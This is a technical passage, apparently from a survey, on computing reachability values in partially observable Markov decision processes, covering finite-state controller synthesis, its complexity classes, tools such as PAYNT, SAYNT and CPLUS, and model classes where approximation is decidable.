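Goal-HSVI, which Karel Horák, Branislav Bošanský and Krishnendu Chatterjee published in 2018, works without discounting future costs. It minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal when every step has a positive cost, and it is guaranteed to converge.

The costs take over the role of discounting. Suppose every step costs at least c, and some known policy reaches the goal from every reachable belief at an expected cost of at most C. An optimal policy then has an expected cost of at most C, so it takes more than N steps with probability at most C/(cN). If the agent switches to the known policy after N steps, it pays at most C more from then on. Ignoring everything an optimal policy might do after step N therefore adds at most

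C²/(cN)

to the expected cost. With c = 1 and C = 20, 40,000 steps are enough for an error of 0.01. The same reason makes the lowest expected cost approximable when the agent must reach the target with probability 1, as an earlier section described.

Reachability problems have no such cost. A run that reaches the target after a million steps counts as much as one that reaches it immediately, so a solver cannot ignore long runs. A run that never reaches the target counts as a failure, whereas with such a cost its total would be infinite.

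One could try to translate reachability into costs by charging 1 for a failure, letting the agent give up at any time for the same cost, and charging a small amount for each step. In variant A, with a charge of 0.05 per watch, the best rule is to wait for a lead of two signals. Its expected cost is 0.164, of which 0.030 comes from failures and 0.134 from watching, so the car can succeed with probability at least 0.836. Computing the lowest cost exactly gives no better bound at this charge, because that cost includes the watching. A smaller charge brings the bound closer to the true value of 1, but always from below.

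## What do finite-memory policies make possible?

Every lower bound in the previous section comes from a concrete policy. If that policy is a finite-state controller, a program can calculate its success probability without exploring beliefs, in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the controller. A designer can therefore search for a good controller with any method, however unreliable, and still prove the resulting controller's success probability.

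### The Markov chain that a controller induces

A finite-state controller has a finite set N of memory states, one of which is the starting state, and two tables. In memory state n, after observation z, the controller takes the action γ(n, z) and moves to the memory state δ(n, z). Assume that each model state s has one fixed observation o(s). (In the crossing example, the model state then has to include the latest signal as well as the pedestrian's intention.) The controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain whose states are pairs of a model state and a memory state. The chain moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

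T(s, γ(n, o(s)), s′) if n′ = δ(n, o(s)), and 0 otherwise.

This product chain has |S| · |N| states and no actions left to choose. Let x(s, n) be the probability of reaching the target from the pair (s, n). This probability is 1 if s is a target state and 0 if no path leads from the pair to a target. For every other pair, it is the average of x over the possible next pairs, weighted by their probabilities. These equations are linear, with one unknown per pair, and a computer can solve them in polynomial time.

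In variant B, where each watch ends the run in failure with probability 0.05, three watching states are enough for the best policy. They record a lead of one for "waiting", a tie, and a lead of one for "crossing". A signal that extends a lead to two triggers the matching action. Suppose the pedestrian means to cross. Each watch then gives the right signal with probability 0.95 · 0.85 = 0.8075 and the wrong one with probability 0.1425. If x₋, x₀ and x₊ are the success probabilities when the right intention is one signal behind, level and one signal ahead, then

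x₋ = 0.8075 x₀

x₀ = 0.8075 x₊ + 0.1425 x₋

x₊ = 0.8075 + 0.1425 x₀

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives x₀ = 0.652 + 0.230 x₀, so x₀ is 0.847. By symmetry, the value is the same if the pedestrian means to wait. This matches the exact value found in the first section. The upper bound of 0.856 from the better five-point grid alone shows that no policy beats this controller by more than 0.01.

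Smaller controllers do a little worse. With two memory states, the car can yield once "crossing" leads by one signal and drive once "waiting" leads by two, succeeding with probability 0.825. With one memory state, it can act on the first signal, succeeding with probability 0.808.

### Finding the best controller of a given size

A controller for variant B with three memory states has nine table positions, one for each combination of a memory state and an observation (no signal yet, "crossing" or "waiting"). Each position holds one of three actions and one of three next memory states, so there are 9⁹ = 387,420,489 such controllers. Checking each one is quick, but no known method always finds the best one without a search that grows exponentially. For deterministic controllers of a fixed size, the threshold problem is NP-complete, even if the controller has only one memory state and reacts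 only to the latest observation.

Controllers that act at random can do better than deterministic ones of the same size. Take the row of four squares from the first section, with the goal on the third and the other three looking alike, and suppose that moves never slip. A deterministic controller with one memory state must always go east or always go west, and it reaches the goal from two of the three starting squares at best. A controller that tosses a coin at every step reaches it with probability 1. (With two memory states, the agent needs no coin, because it can go west once and then east forever.)

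Allowing randomness makes the search for the best controller harder, even when the controller has no memory and receives no observations. Such a controller chooses its action from the same probability distribution at every step. The designer can find the best deterministic controller by trying each action, but *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) shows that finding the best distribution is NP-hard when costs are discounted.

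Their proof starts from a graph in which every node has three neighbours. The model has one state and one action for each node, and action a moves the run to state a. An action costs 1/γ if its node is the current state or a neighbour of it, and nothing otherwise. Since the current state is the previous action, the controller incurs a cost whenever two successive random draws are equal or adjacent. To make this as unlikely as possible, it can draw evenly from a largest set of nodes in which no two are adjacent. If that set has α nodes, the probability of a cost is 1/α, which is the minimum by a 1965 theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus. Computing α is NP-hard, so finding the lowest cost is too.

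A second proof shows that the optimum can be awkward even to write down. Imagine a machine with one of two hidden faults, equally likely, which cost 2 and 3 per step until the operator makes the matching repair. The operator tries repair 1 with probability p at every step and repair 2 otherwise. For γ = 8/9, the expected discounted cost, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

½ · (2/(1 + 8p) + 3/(1 + 8(1 − p))).

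The best p is about 0.437, and the lowest cost is (√2 + √3)²/20, or about 0.495. With more faults, the lowest cost contains a longer sum of square roots. Comparing it with a threshold then requires deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most some whole number. Such a sum can lie extremely close to a whole number, and nobody has proved that a computer can always make this comparison in polynomial time, or even that the problem is in NP. Vlassis and colleagues conclude that placing the controller problem in NP would resolve long-standing open questions. They also show that the problem can be solved with polynomial memory, because it can be written as a system of polynomial inequalities. Their results concern exact optimisation and leave open the complexity of approximation for these random controllers.

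### Controllers as unknown probabilities

The same inequalities arise for controllers with memory. A parametric Markov chain is a Markov chain in which some transition probabilities are unknowns, or formulas in unknowns. Parameter synthesis means finding values of the unknowns that make the chain meet a requirement. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) showed that finding a randomized controller with k memory states is the same problem as parameter synthesis.

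In their example, the controller takes action a₁ with probability 0.5, the model then moves to a certain state with probability 0.6, and the controller keeps its memory state with probability 0.5. The product chain therefore makes this move with probability 0.5 · 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.15. If the designer hasn't yet fixed the controller, the probability is p · 0.6 · q, with p and q unknown. Model states with the same observation share the same unknowns because the agent cannot tell them apart. The valid choices of values for the unknowns correspond exactly to the controllers with k memory states.

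In variant B, let a controller without memory act on the latest signal with probability p and watch again otherwise. Its success probability is

0.8075p / (0.05 + 0.95p),

which grows with p, so the best choice is p = 1 and the result is the 0.808 from above. With many unknowns, the formula is a ratio of large polynomials with many local optima, and Junges and colleagues pass it to tools built for parameter synthesis. They found that a small amount of memory was often enough on typical benchmarks.

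The exact complexity class of these problems is ETR, named after the existential theory of the reals. It contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can translate into the question of whether some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities, such as x² + y² < 1 and xy > 0.4. ETR lies between NP and PSPACE (*The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, 2020). *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) proves that several variants of parameter synthesis are ETR-complete. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), this holds even for parametric chains without loops and a threshold of 1/2.

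| What the controller can use | Deterministic | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | polynomial time | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| The latest observation | NP-complete | ETR-complete |
| A fixed number of memory states | NP-complete | ETR-complete |
| Any finite number of memory states | undecidable | undecidable |

The last row follows from the earlier proofs because finite-state controllers can carry out the finite plans in them. So no algorithm can compute, for every model, a number of memory states at which the search for a controller can safely stop. If one could, solving the fixed-size problem for that number would decide the threshold problem.

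Sometimes no finite number of memory states is enough to achieve the best possible result, as in variant A, where a larger controller can always wait for a larger lead.

### Searching a family of controllers at once

*Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) describes how the tool PAYNT searches for deterministic controllers by discarding whole families of them at once. PAYNT replaces a family with a single fully observable MDP, in which a policy may follow a different member of the family in every state. The best such policy does at least as well as any controller in the family, so its value is an upper bound. If the bound is below the value of the best controller found so far, PAYNT discards the family. If the best policy chooses the same action wherever the observation and memory state are the same, it is itself a controller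 and PAYNT keeps it. Otherwise, PAYNT picks an observation and memory state where the choices conflict and splits the family there.

Variant B has 27 controllers with one memory state, since each of the three observations gets one of three actions. The first bound is 1, because the relaxed policy can yield or drive immediately according to the pedestrian's true intention. Splitting on the opening action gives three families of nine. The bound is 0.5 for the families that open with "yield" or "drive" and 0.95 for the family that opens with "watch". Once PAYNT finds the controller that acts on the first signal, which succeeds with probability 0.808, it can discard the "yield" and "drive" families without checking their 18 controllers. It then splits the remaining nine and finds nothing better.

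PAYNT can also use a failing controller to rule out others. It looks for a small part of the product chain that causes the failure even under the best possible outcome for the family everywhere else. Every controller that makes the same choices in that part must also fail. This doesn't help on many models, but on one 900-state grid, the default search found no acceptable controller in 30 minutes, while the combined search found one in 3 seconds.

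If no controller in a family is good enough, PAYNT adds memory, but only for the observation where the conflict matters most. In a slippery maze with eleven cells, a controller without memory cannot reach the target with probability 1, because two cells that look alike require opposite moves. PAYNT added memory for that observation and then for one other, and found a controller that reaches the target in 7.17 steps on average. PAYNT also tries to avoid testing controllers that differ only in the names of their memory states. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that this shortcut can discard the best controller when PAYNT applies it repeatedly.

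The resulting controllers are small. In the Hallway benchmark, a robot with 61 possible states must reach a target in as few steps as possible. An earlier method by Akshat Kumar and Shlomo Zilberstein, which solves linear programs with integer variables, took 3,345 seconds to find a controller with 14 additional memory states that needs 15.1 steps on average. On a slightly different version of the model, PAYNT took 156 seconds to find one with three memory states that needs 14.9 steps. On the Rocks model, however, PAYNT did not get below an expected cost of 42, whereas Storm found the optimum of 20.

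### Coupling the search with belief exploration

PAYNT performs poorly when a good controller needs much memory, and Storm's belief exploration does so when it has to stop far from the target. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) combines the two in a program called SAYNT, which alternates between 60 seconds of PAYNT's search and 10 seconds of Storm's exploration.

The search helps the exploration by supplying a better estimate wherever the exploration stops. The product chain of PAYNT's controller already gives the values x(s, n). If the controller starts in memory state n at belief b, it succeeds with probability Σ b(s) x(s, n), summed over the states s, and Storm uses the highest of these values over all n. For example, at belief 0.85 in variant B, the three-state controller gives 0.85 · 0.928 + 0.15 · 0.684 = 0.892, while acting immediately gives 0.85. The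 combined policy is again a finite-state controller, with one memory state for each explored belief plus those of the controller that takes over where the exploration stops.

Storm's policy can also guide PAYNT's search by showing which actions are worth trying after each observation and how much memory they might need. In one small example with about 20 billion candidate controllers, PAYNT needed 105 runs of the model checker to find the best one on its own and 23 with Storm's hints.

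The table shows the best value that each program found within 15 minutes, along with a bound on what any policy could achieve.

| Model | States | Objective | PAYNT | Storm | SAYNT | Bound over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes+ | 2,741 | fewest steps | 8,223 | 18,870 | 4,805 | at least 4,805 |
| Drone | 1,226 | highest probability | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | at most 0.98 |
| Refuel, small | 208 | highest probability | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.67 | at most 0.78 |
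| Network | about 17,000 | lowest cost | 11.04 | 10.27 | 10 | at least 4.31 |
| Refuel, large | 6,834 | highest probability | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | at most 0.99 |

Lanes+ is a synthetic model that its designers built to defeat each of the two methods when used alone. On a larger Drone model with about 13,000 states, SAYNT reached 0.96, compared with 0.68 for Storm alone, with a controller half the size. SAYNT also used three to four times less memory than Storm. However, in a preliminary comparison with common discount factors, the point-based solver SARSOP beat SAYNT on most benchmarks.

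The last column addresses whether a verified controller is optimal, which verification alone does not show. If PAYNT finishes searching all controllers of one size, it proves that its result is the best of that size, but a larger controller may be better. In Hallway, Storm found a controller that needs only 12.55 steps, but it has about 2,000 table entries instead of 86. Judging a controller against all policies requires an independent upper bound from a method like those in the previous section. For Lanes+, the controller's value equals the bound, so the controller is optimal. For the large Refuel model, the two values are 0.24 and 0.99, so the controller may be far from optimal. A designer can ignore such a gap if the controller already meets the requirement.

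### Learning a controller from a planner

CPLUS, a method that Chakraborty and colleagues published in May 2026, generalises from the actions that the sampling planner DESPOT returns for particular histories, instead of searching through controllers. It does this by following L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata from queries. CPLUS keeps a table with a row for each history it has considered and a column for each possible continuation, and fills the cells with the planner's actions. Histories with identical rows become one memory state.

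In one example, a robot on a 4 × 3 grid sees only the colour of its square. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot must stay on the safe squares forever with probability above 0.7. The first table gives a controller with one memory state, which always moves the robot right. Storm finds that under this controller the robot leaves the grid within four steps with probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656, which is too high. CPLUS then finds a point in the failing run where the planner would have acted differently and adds a column to the table. The new table gives a controller with four memory states, which moves the robot right three times and then back and forth between two safe squares. All three moves right succeed with probability 0.729.

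If the planner behaves like some finite-state controller that meets the requirement with some margin, CPLUS is guaranteed to return a correct controller, though not necessarily that one. Otherwise it may run forever or stop without finding one.

Each program had a limit of 600 seconds. In the card games, one card in the deck is missing or duplicated, and the player must draw cards and guess which one within a fixed number of steps. The table gives the number of memory states in each controller that met the requirement, and the time.

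| Problem | Required probability | CPLUS asking DESPOT | CPLUS asking Storm | PAYNT | Storm's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 16 states | 0.99 | 25 (78 s) | 24 (49 s) | 5 (1.4 s) | 1.00 |
| Corridor of 50 moves | 0.99 | 53 (139 s) | 53 (23 s) | none | 1.00 |
| Missing card, 5 cards | 0.5 | 118 (45 s) | 47 (16 s) | none | 0.85 |
| Duplicated card, 4 cards | 0.5 | 356 (225 s) | 108 (184 s) | none | 0.56 |
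| Duplicated card, 5 cards | 0.5 | none | none | none | 0.51 |

CPLUS can find larger controllers than PAYNT can. The corridor is the clearest example, because its solution is simple (go right 50 times, then down) but requires counting many steps. Storm's policy, however, met the threshold in every row. On the random grids with holes from an earlier section, where Storm found nothing, PAYNT did better than CPLUS. At least one of the two older tools met the threshold in every case that CPLUS solved, so the benefits of CPLUS so far are that it produces smaller controllers than Storm and gives users another method to try. For example, in the five-card missing-card game, Storm explored 919 beliefs, while CPLUS condensed the policy into 47 memory states.

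CPLUS slows down when a model has many observations, because each one adds rows to the table. It also cannot directly handle reachability without a step limit, because no finite part of a run can prove that it will never reach the target. The researchers therefore set a horizon of 100 steps for the hallway problems, which still gives a valid lower bound.

*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (2024), a predecessor of CPLUS, applies L* to a policy that Storm has computed in advance, whereas CPLUS queries only the histories it needs.

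### Controllers from neural networks

Many agents that act under partial observation use a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of numbers carried from step to step. *Task-aware verifiable RNN-based policies for partially observable Markov decision processes* (Steven Carr, Nils Jansen and Ufuk Topcu, 2021) gives a way to verify such policies. The method is to train a network, group its memory values into finitely many classes, and treat each class as a memory state of a controller. A model checker then analyses the product chain. If the controller does not meet the specification, the failing runs show where the network needs more training. An earlier paper by Carr and others also used counterexamples in this way.

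Model checking a controller extracted from a network is as rigorous as model checking any other controller. Chakraborty and colleagues write that extracting automata from networks gives no formal guarantees, which is true of the extraction itself because the controller may not behave like the network.

The guarantee applies only to the controller, so someone who deploys the network instead is running an unverified policy. The network is also a finite-state controller in principle, but with 64 memory values of 32 bits each, it has up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ memory states, so its product chain is too large to build.

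Verifying a controller can still give a guarantee for the network if the two rarely disagree. Suppose both are deterministic, the controller succeeds with probability p, and d is the probability that the network chooses a different action at least once during a run. The two produce the same run until they first disagree, so the network succeeds with probability at least p − d. This bound weakens as runs get longer because d grows with the number of steps. If the network departs from the controller with probability 0.001 at each step, d is at most 0.02 over 20 steps, but over 1,000 steps the same calculation shows only that d is at most 1, which guarantees nothing.

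For tasks that end, a designer can estimate d by running the controller alongside the network in simulation. If they never disagree in 10,000 independent runs, d is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. This statistical evidence about the network's behavior in the model is weaker than the proof for the controller.

The other option is to deploy the controller itself. It may perform worse than the network it came from, but the product chain gives its exact success probability, and each step takes only two table lookups.

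## Which kinds of model escape undecidability?

The undecidability proofs rely on a hidden state that keeps changing at random without the agent observing what changed. Several kinds of model lack this feature, and for many of them an algorithm can compute lower and upper bounds on the reachability value that are guaranteed to converge. In some of these models, all the uncertainty is present at the start and can only shrink, while in others the agent learns the true state from time to time.

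### Chance that acts only at the start

In a deterministic POMDP, the current state and the action determine both the next state and the observation, so the agent is uncertain only about the initial state. The board game Mastermind is an example. One player hides a code, and the answer to each guess depends only on the code and the guess.

Such a model has finitely many reachable beliefs. After any history, each possible starting state has either led to a single current state or been ruled out, and those that remain keep their relative probabilities. A model with n states and k possible starting states therefore has at most (n + 1)ᵏ reachable beliefs, so linear programming can solve its belief MDP exactly. In the row of four squares with the goal on the third, if moves never slip, an agent that moves east twice without seeing the goal must be on the fourth square.

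The number of beliefs can still be exponential, and a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. Suppose one of k deterministic finite automata is chosen uniformly at random, and a blind agent must play a word that the chosen automaton accepts. If some word is accepted by all k automata, the value is 1, and otherwise it is at most 1 − 1/k. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether such a word exists is PSPACE-complete, so even approximating the value to within 1/(3k) is PSPACE-hard.

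A modeller can test whether a model is deterministic by checking that every row of its transition and observation tables has a single nonzero entry. A slipping wheel or a noisy sensor violates this condition.

Quasi-deterministic POMDPs allow noisy observations but require deterministic transitions. Variant A of the crossing example belongs to this class because the pedestrian's intention never changes and only the signals are random. It has infinitely many reachable beliefs, so the argument for deterministic models does not apply, but a newer algorithm described below covers it.

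An agent that sees the true state after a fixed delay also has finitely many beliefs, because the last state it saw and its actions since then determine the belief. With 100 states, three actions and a delay of three steps, there are at most 100 · 3³ = 2,700 beliefs once the first report has arrived. This argument no longer works if reports can get lost or arrive arbitrarily late.

### Models that reveal their state

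A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the belief support shrinks to a single state infinitely often with probability 1. A system that keeps resetting at random has this property if each reset is observable. A POMDP is strongly revealing if every possible transition has a positive probability of producing a signal that identifies the new state with certainty. *Revelations* introduced both definitions to make the finite belief-support MDP reliable for analyzing objectives about infinite runs, which it is not in general.

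If a policy depends only on the support, and a support comes up infinitely often, revelations ensure that every state in that support is the true one infinitely often. This is because the agent keeps returning to a known state and reaching the support from there by the same path, so each state's probability of being the true one is the same every time. An algorithm can therefore give the whole support the most important label among its states.

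How far this works depends on the objective. Suppose some states are good and others are bad. A parity objective with priorities 0, 1 and 2 can require a run to visit good states infinitely often *or* bad states only finitely often. With priorities 1, 2 and 3, it can require both.

| Objective, to satisfy with probability 1 | Weakly revealing | Strongly revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Good infinitely often or bad finitely often (priorities 0, 1, 2) | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
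| Good infinitely often and bad finitely often (priorities 1, 2, 3) | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| Any parity objective | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

This example shows why weak revelation is not enough when the objective requires both infinitely many good events and only finitely many bad ones. A device starts each round in a state that the agent can see. Each time the agent waits, the device may reset, which the agent notices. If it doesn't reset and isn't ready yet, it becomes ready with probability 1/2, without any signal. Committing produces a good event if the device is ready and a bad one if it isn't, and then a new round begins. After n waits in a row without a reset, the device is still not ready with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the agent commits in round n only after n such waits, the probabilities of a bad event are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Their sum is finite, so with probability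 1 there are finitely many bad events and infinitely many good ones.

The belief-support MDP does not capture this policy, because "not ready" remains possible after any number of waits and every commitment looks equally risky. No finite-state controller succeeds either, for the same reason as in the endless series of crossings described earlier. To prove undecidability, Belly and colleagues replace the waiting with an arbitrary probabilistic automaton. The agent can then win with probability 1 if and only if the automaton has value 1. In a strongly revealing version of the device, the agent would sometimes observe the step from "not ready" to "ready", so it could wait until then and commit without risk.

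Weak revelation does not make reachability values approximable either. Starting from a blind POMDP in the gap theorem, we can let every action before "stop" send the run back to the start with probability 1/2, regardless of the hidden state, with the agent observing each reset. The new model is weakly revealing. Its reachability value is unchanged, because the agent can repeat any word until no reset interrupts it and then stop.

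Even under strong revelation, no algorithm can decide whether a player in a game with an opponent can ensure, with probability 1 against every opponent, that bad states occur only finitely often. Dietmar Berwanger and Anup Basil Mathew found in 2017 that parity games are decidable under a stricter condition, in which a revelation is certain within a bounded number of steps.

Testing for strong revelation takes polynomial time because it only requires checking each transition, but testing for weak revelation is EXPTIME-complete. Revelations can also be very rare. *Revelations* gives a weakly revealing model with n + 2 states and a single action in which no revelation can occur before step 2ⁿ − 1.

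### Optimistic bounds for other models

Strong revelation can also help analyze a POMDP that lacks it. The model can be modified so that each step also reveals the new state with a small probability δ. An agent can ignore the extra signals, so if no policy satisfies an objective with probability 1 in the modified model, none does in the original. *Revelations* recommends this as a second test, after the quicker test of making the state fully visible.

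The same trick gives upper bounds on reachability values. If each watch in variant B reveals the intention with probability 0.1, the value rises from 0.847 to 0.866, and with probability 0.01 it rises to 0.849. But for the small machine that amplifies an advantage, the bound is as useless as the grid bounds, because with x = 1/2 it is 1 for every δ > 0, while the true value is 1/2.

### Probabilities and long-run averages in revealing models

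For strongly revealing models, *Revealing POMDPs* proved that an algorithm can approximate the value of every parity objective, including reachability, in exponential time. These models also always have an optimal policy, so almost-sure and limit-sure success are the same. Variant A has no optimal policy, because its value is 1 but no single policy achieves it. If each watch revealed the intention with probability 0.01, a car that kept watching until then would succeed with probability exactly 1.

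The proof starts with the probability that the agent reaches a target state and knows it has done so. An action is reliable at a belief if taking it does not lower the best achievable probability. If the agent chooses randomly among reliable actions, then from any belief it has at least a fixed chance of reaching, within a fixed number of steps, a known state where the outcome is decided. The probability that a run remains undecided therefore shrinks at a computable rate, so the algorithm can compute a long enough horizon, which is impossible for POMDPs in general. It then approximates the value at that horizon using finitely many representative beliefs. A parity objective reduces to this case because the agent has to reach a known state from which it can satisfy the objective with probability 1.

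The long-run average reward is harder to handle. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, September 2026) shows that approximating it is EXPTIME-complete for strongly revealing models. The algorithm looks for end components of the belief-support MDP, which are sets of supports, with allowed actions for each, where the agent can stay forever and move between any two supports. Within a maximal component, the best average does not depend on the starting belief, because an agent starting from one belief can match an agent starting from another. It can wait for a revelation, steer to the state that the other agent learned it was in, and then copy that agent's behaviour. This adds only a finite delay, which does not affect the long-run average.

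The algorithm then turns the problem into reachability. Whenever the agent learns its state, it may "commit". For example, if it could earn an average reward of 0.7 by staying in the best component that contains this state, committing leads to the target with probability 0.7 and to a dead end otherwise. The best probability of reaching the target equals the best average reward in the original model. Allowing an error of 0.49 would not make the problem any easier, because the hardness proof uses models whose value is either 0 or 1.

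Asadi and colleagues also describe a realistic system of this kind. Several sensors each monitor one variable, and at every step each sensor reports either the variable's exact value or nothing. If the sensors fail independently, there is always some chance that all of them report at once, so the model is strongly revealing. If ten sensors each report with probability 0.9, all ten report at 35% of steps. If each reports with probability 0.5, all ten report about once in 1,000 steps. An engineer can compute the model's value with a cheap and an expensive set of sensors, and buy the expensive set if the gain exceeds the extra cost.

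The condition fails if a sensor can give a wrong reading that looks like a right one, like the signals in the crossing example. It also fails if a changing variable has no sensor and the other variables do not determine it.

### Models that never lose information

In February 2026, Fijalkow and colleagues introduced posterior-deterministic POMDPs, which never have to reveal their state. In these models, each combination of state, action and observation allows at most one next state. Transitions may be random, but an agent that knows the current state can identify the next one from its action and observation, so once it learns the state, it always knows it.

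The belief support never grows in such a model, because after an action and an observation each state in it leads to at most one new state. The support can grow in the row of squares with slipping moves. An agent that knows it is on the first square and moves east ends up on the first or the second square, which look alike, so its belief support grows from one state to two.

A program can test the condition in polynomial time by checking each combination of state, action and observation. The following table sorts the examples so far, assuming the agent can see when a run has ended.

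| Model | Quasi-deterministic | Posterior-deterministic | Weakly revealing | Strongly revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, variant A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Crossing, variant B (watching can end the run) | no | yes | yes | no |
| Possibly cracked machine | no | yes | no | no |
| Four squares, moves can slip | no | no | yes | no |
| Machine that amplifies an advantage | no | no | no | no |

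Realistic systems are not posterior-deterministic when something hidden changes at random and the observations don't reveal the change, as when a robot slips without noticing, a disease progresses between tests, or a machine that starts out sound cracks during use. A modeller can sometimes restore the condition by making the random choice at the start. If the machine can only crack during its first ten steps, the hidden starting state can include the step at which it will crack, or "never", which gives eleven possible values. A machine that may crack at any time in an unlimited run would need infinitely many values.

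### The tree and its two obstacles

The main theorem is that an algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every posterior-deterministic POMDP to any precision. The algorithm explores a tree of beliefs that branches on each action and then on each observation. Like the exploration methods for general POMDPs, it computes lower and upper bounds on the value, and the gap between them is at most the weight of the undecided branches. Two things can keep that weight from shrinking to zero.

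The run may be able to stay among the same supports forever, as it does in variant A while the car keeps watching. Fijalkow and colleagues handle this case with the end components of the belief-support MDP, which they call support end components.

The other obstacle is a support that the run could leave at every step but may never leave. This happens with the possibly cracked machine if the operator must eventually certify it as sound or scrap it as cracked. Here the algorithm removes from a belief every state whose probability is below ε/(2n), where ε is the permitted error and n is the number of states. With five states (sound, cracked, broken, success and failure) and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01. After seven steps without a break, the probability of a crack is 1/129, so the algorithm drops the cracked state and certifies the machine. This gives a lower bound of 0.996, and the true value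 is 1.

The support never grows, so cuts can remove at most n states along any branch, and their total error is at most ε/2. In a general POMDP, a removed state could come back and the algorithm would have to remove it repeatedly, so the errors could add up without limit.

### Learning inside a support end component

All supports in a support end component have the same size, because the agent can return from any of them to any other and supports never grow. So while the agent stays inside, no observation can rule out a state, and each state moves to its own distinct successor. The agent can still learn from how often each observation occurs.

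Two states in a support are indistinguishable if every observation has the same probability from both, now and after any history inside the component. A component is distinguishing if it contains two distinguishable states.

In a distinguishing component, the agent can learn which class of indistinguishable states contains the true one, with as much confidence as it likes, by choosing randomly among the allowed actions for long enough. The probability that the agent assigns to each starting state is a martingale, so its expected value after the next step equals its present value. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. But if two states are distinguishable, observations keep arriving that multiply the odds between them by a factor other than 1, as the signals in variant A do. There are only finitely many such factors, so the odds cannot converge to a positive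 number, and one of the two probabilities must converge to 0.

Since staying in the component costs nothing, the agent can do as well as if somebody told it the class. The algorithm therefore splits the belief into its classes and adds up their values:

V(b) = Σ V(b restricted to C), summed over the classes C.

For variant A, the classes are {cross} and {wait}. Each has probability 1/2 and a way to succeed with certainty, so the value is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The algorithm finds this value in a tree three levels deep. No finite exploration of the actual beliefs could bring the upper and lower bounds together as neatly.

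In a component that is not distinguishing, the agent learns nothing by staying inside. Moving between states only rearranges the same probabilities among them, so there are at most n! reachable beliefs. To reach the target, the agent has to leave by taking an action that the component does not allow, so the algorithm lists every pair of a reachable belief and such an action and picks the best pair. If the signals in variant A were right only half the time, the exits would be "yield" and "drive" at belief 1/2, and the value would be 1/2.

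Variant B has no component at {cross, wait}, because every watch may end the run. In this variant the algorithm explores the signals one by one, and the probability of the undecided branches falls with each watch.

### How long it takes

The proof that the algorithm stops shows that a branch with a minimum weight must reach a known result, a split or a cut within N = 2ⁿ⁺¹ levels. Otherwise, the actions on the tree would form a support end component larger than the maximal ones that the algorithm used. The weight of the undecided branches, counted by how much their supports can still shrink, therefore falls by a factor of at least 1 − c every N + 1 levels, where

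c = (pθ)ᴺ / 2ⁿ,

p is the smallest positive probability in the model and θ = ε/(2n). For variant A, with four states and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed depth is about 6 · 10⁹⁰ levels, although three are enough.

In general, the depth is doubly exponential in the size of the model and the tree is triply exponential, so the problem is in 3EXPTIME. This upper bound may be far higher than the time actually needed. The common-word problem above shows only that approximation is PSPACE-hard, which leaves a very wide gap between the lower and upper bounds. The theorem covers only approximation, so it does not settle the case where the value equals the threshold.

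### Several possible environments

A multiple-environment MDP consists of finitely many MDPs, called environments, with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. The agent sees the current state but does not know which environment it is in. Jean-François Raskin and Ocan Sankur introduced the model in 2014. Researchers have used similar models in conservation biology, where experts disagree about how a population will respond to an intervention, and in medicine, where estimates of a treatment's effects differ between studies.

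If each environment has a known prior probability, the model is a posterior-deterministic POMDP. Its hidden state is a pair of environment and visible state, the environment never changes, and the agent observes the rest. Fijalkow and colleagues' algorithm therefore applies. (A pedestrian's fixed intention can play the part of the environment.)

Raskin and Sankur studied the case of two environments and already had the main ideas. A transition that is possible in only one environment reveals that environment. They called a set of states and actions a double end component if it is an end component in both environments. If some action in the component has different transition probabilities in the two environments, the agent can repeat it until it is almost sure which environment it is in. If no action does, only the component's exits matter. The 2026 algorithm has to handle more cases, because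 a support may fall into several classes and infinitely many beliefs may be reachable within one component.

Most researchers studying these models look for a policy that does well in every environment, without assuming a prior. This problem is related to the one with a prior, because a policy's worst result over the environments cannot exceed its average under any prior. An upper bound on the best average under any one prior is therefore also an upper bound on what a policy can guarantee in every environment.

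To use this class, a modeller has to list the environments. If an unknown slip probability could be any number between 0 and 0.2, there are infinitely many environments, so the theorem covers only a finite selection of those values. The model also does not fit if the environment can change unnoticed, for example when a patient stops responding to a drug.

### Blind models with limited randomness

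Probabilistic automata correspond to blind POMDPs. Automata theorists have found classes of these automata that escape undecidability by limiting how often random choices can branch or how their effects can build up.

An automaton has bounded ambiguity if, for some fixed k, no word has more than k accepting runs, which are paths through the automaton that read the word and end in acceptance. A blind agent that faces one of k deterministic devices is an example. With k = 1, a word's acceptance probability is a single product of transition probabilities. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so finding the best word becomes a shortest-path problem. For larger k, an algorithm has to balance k such sums. Nathanaël Fijalkow, Cristian Riveros and James Worrell showed in 2017 that, for any fixed k, an algorithm can approximate the value in polynomial time.

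A program can test for bounded ambiguity in polynomial time. Ambiguity is unbounded if, among the states that matter for acceptance, the same word can lead from a state p back to p, from p to a different state q, and from q back to q. A model of a machine part that may wear out silently at any step has this pattern, with p as "sound" and q as "worn".

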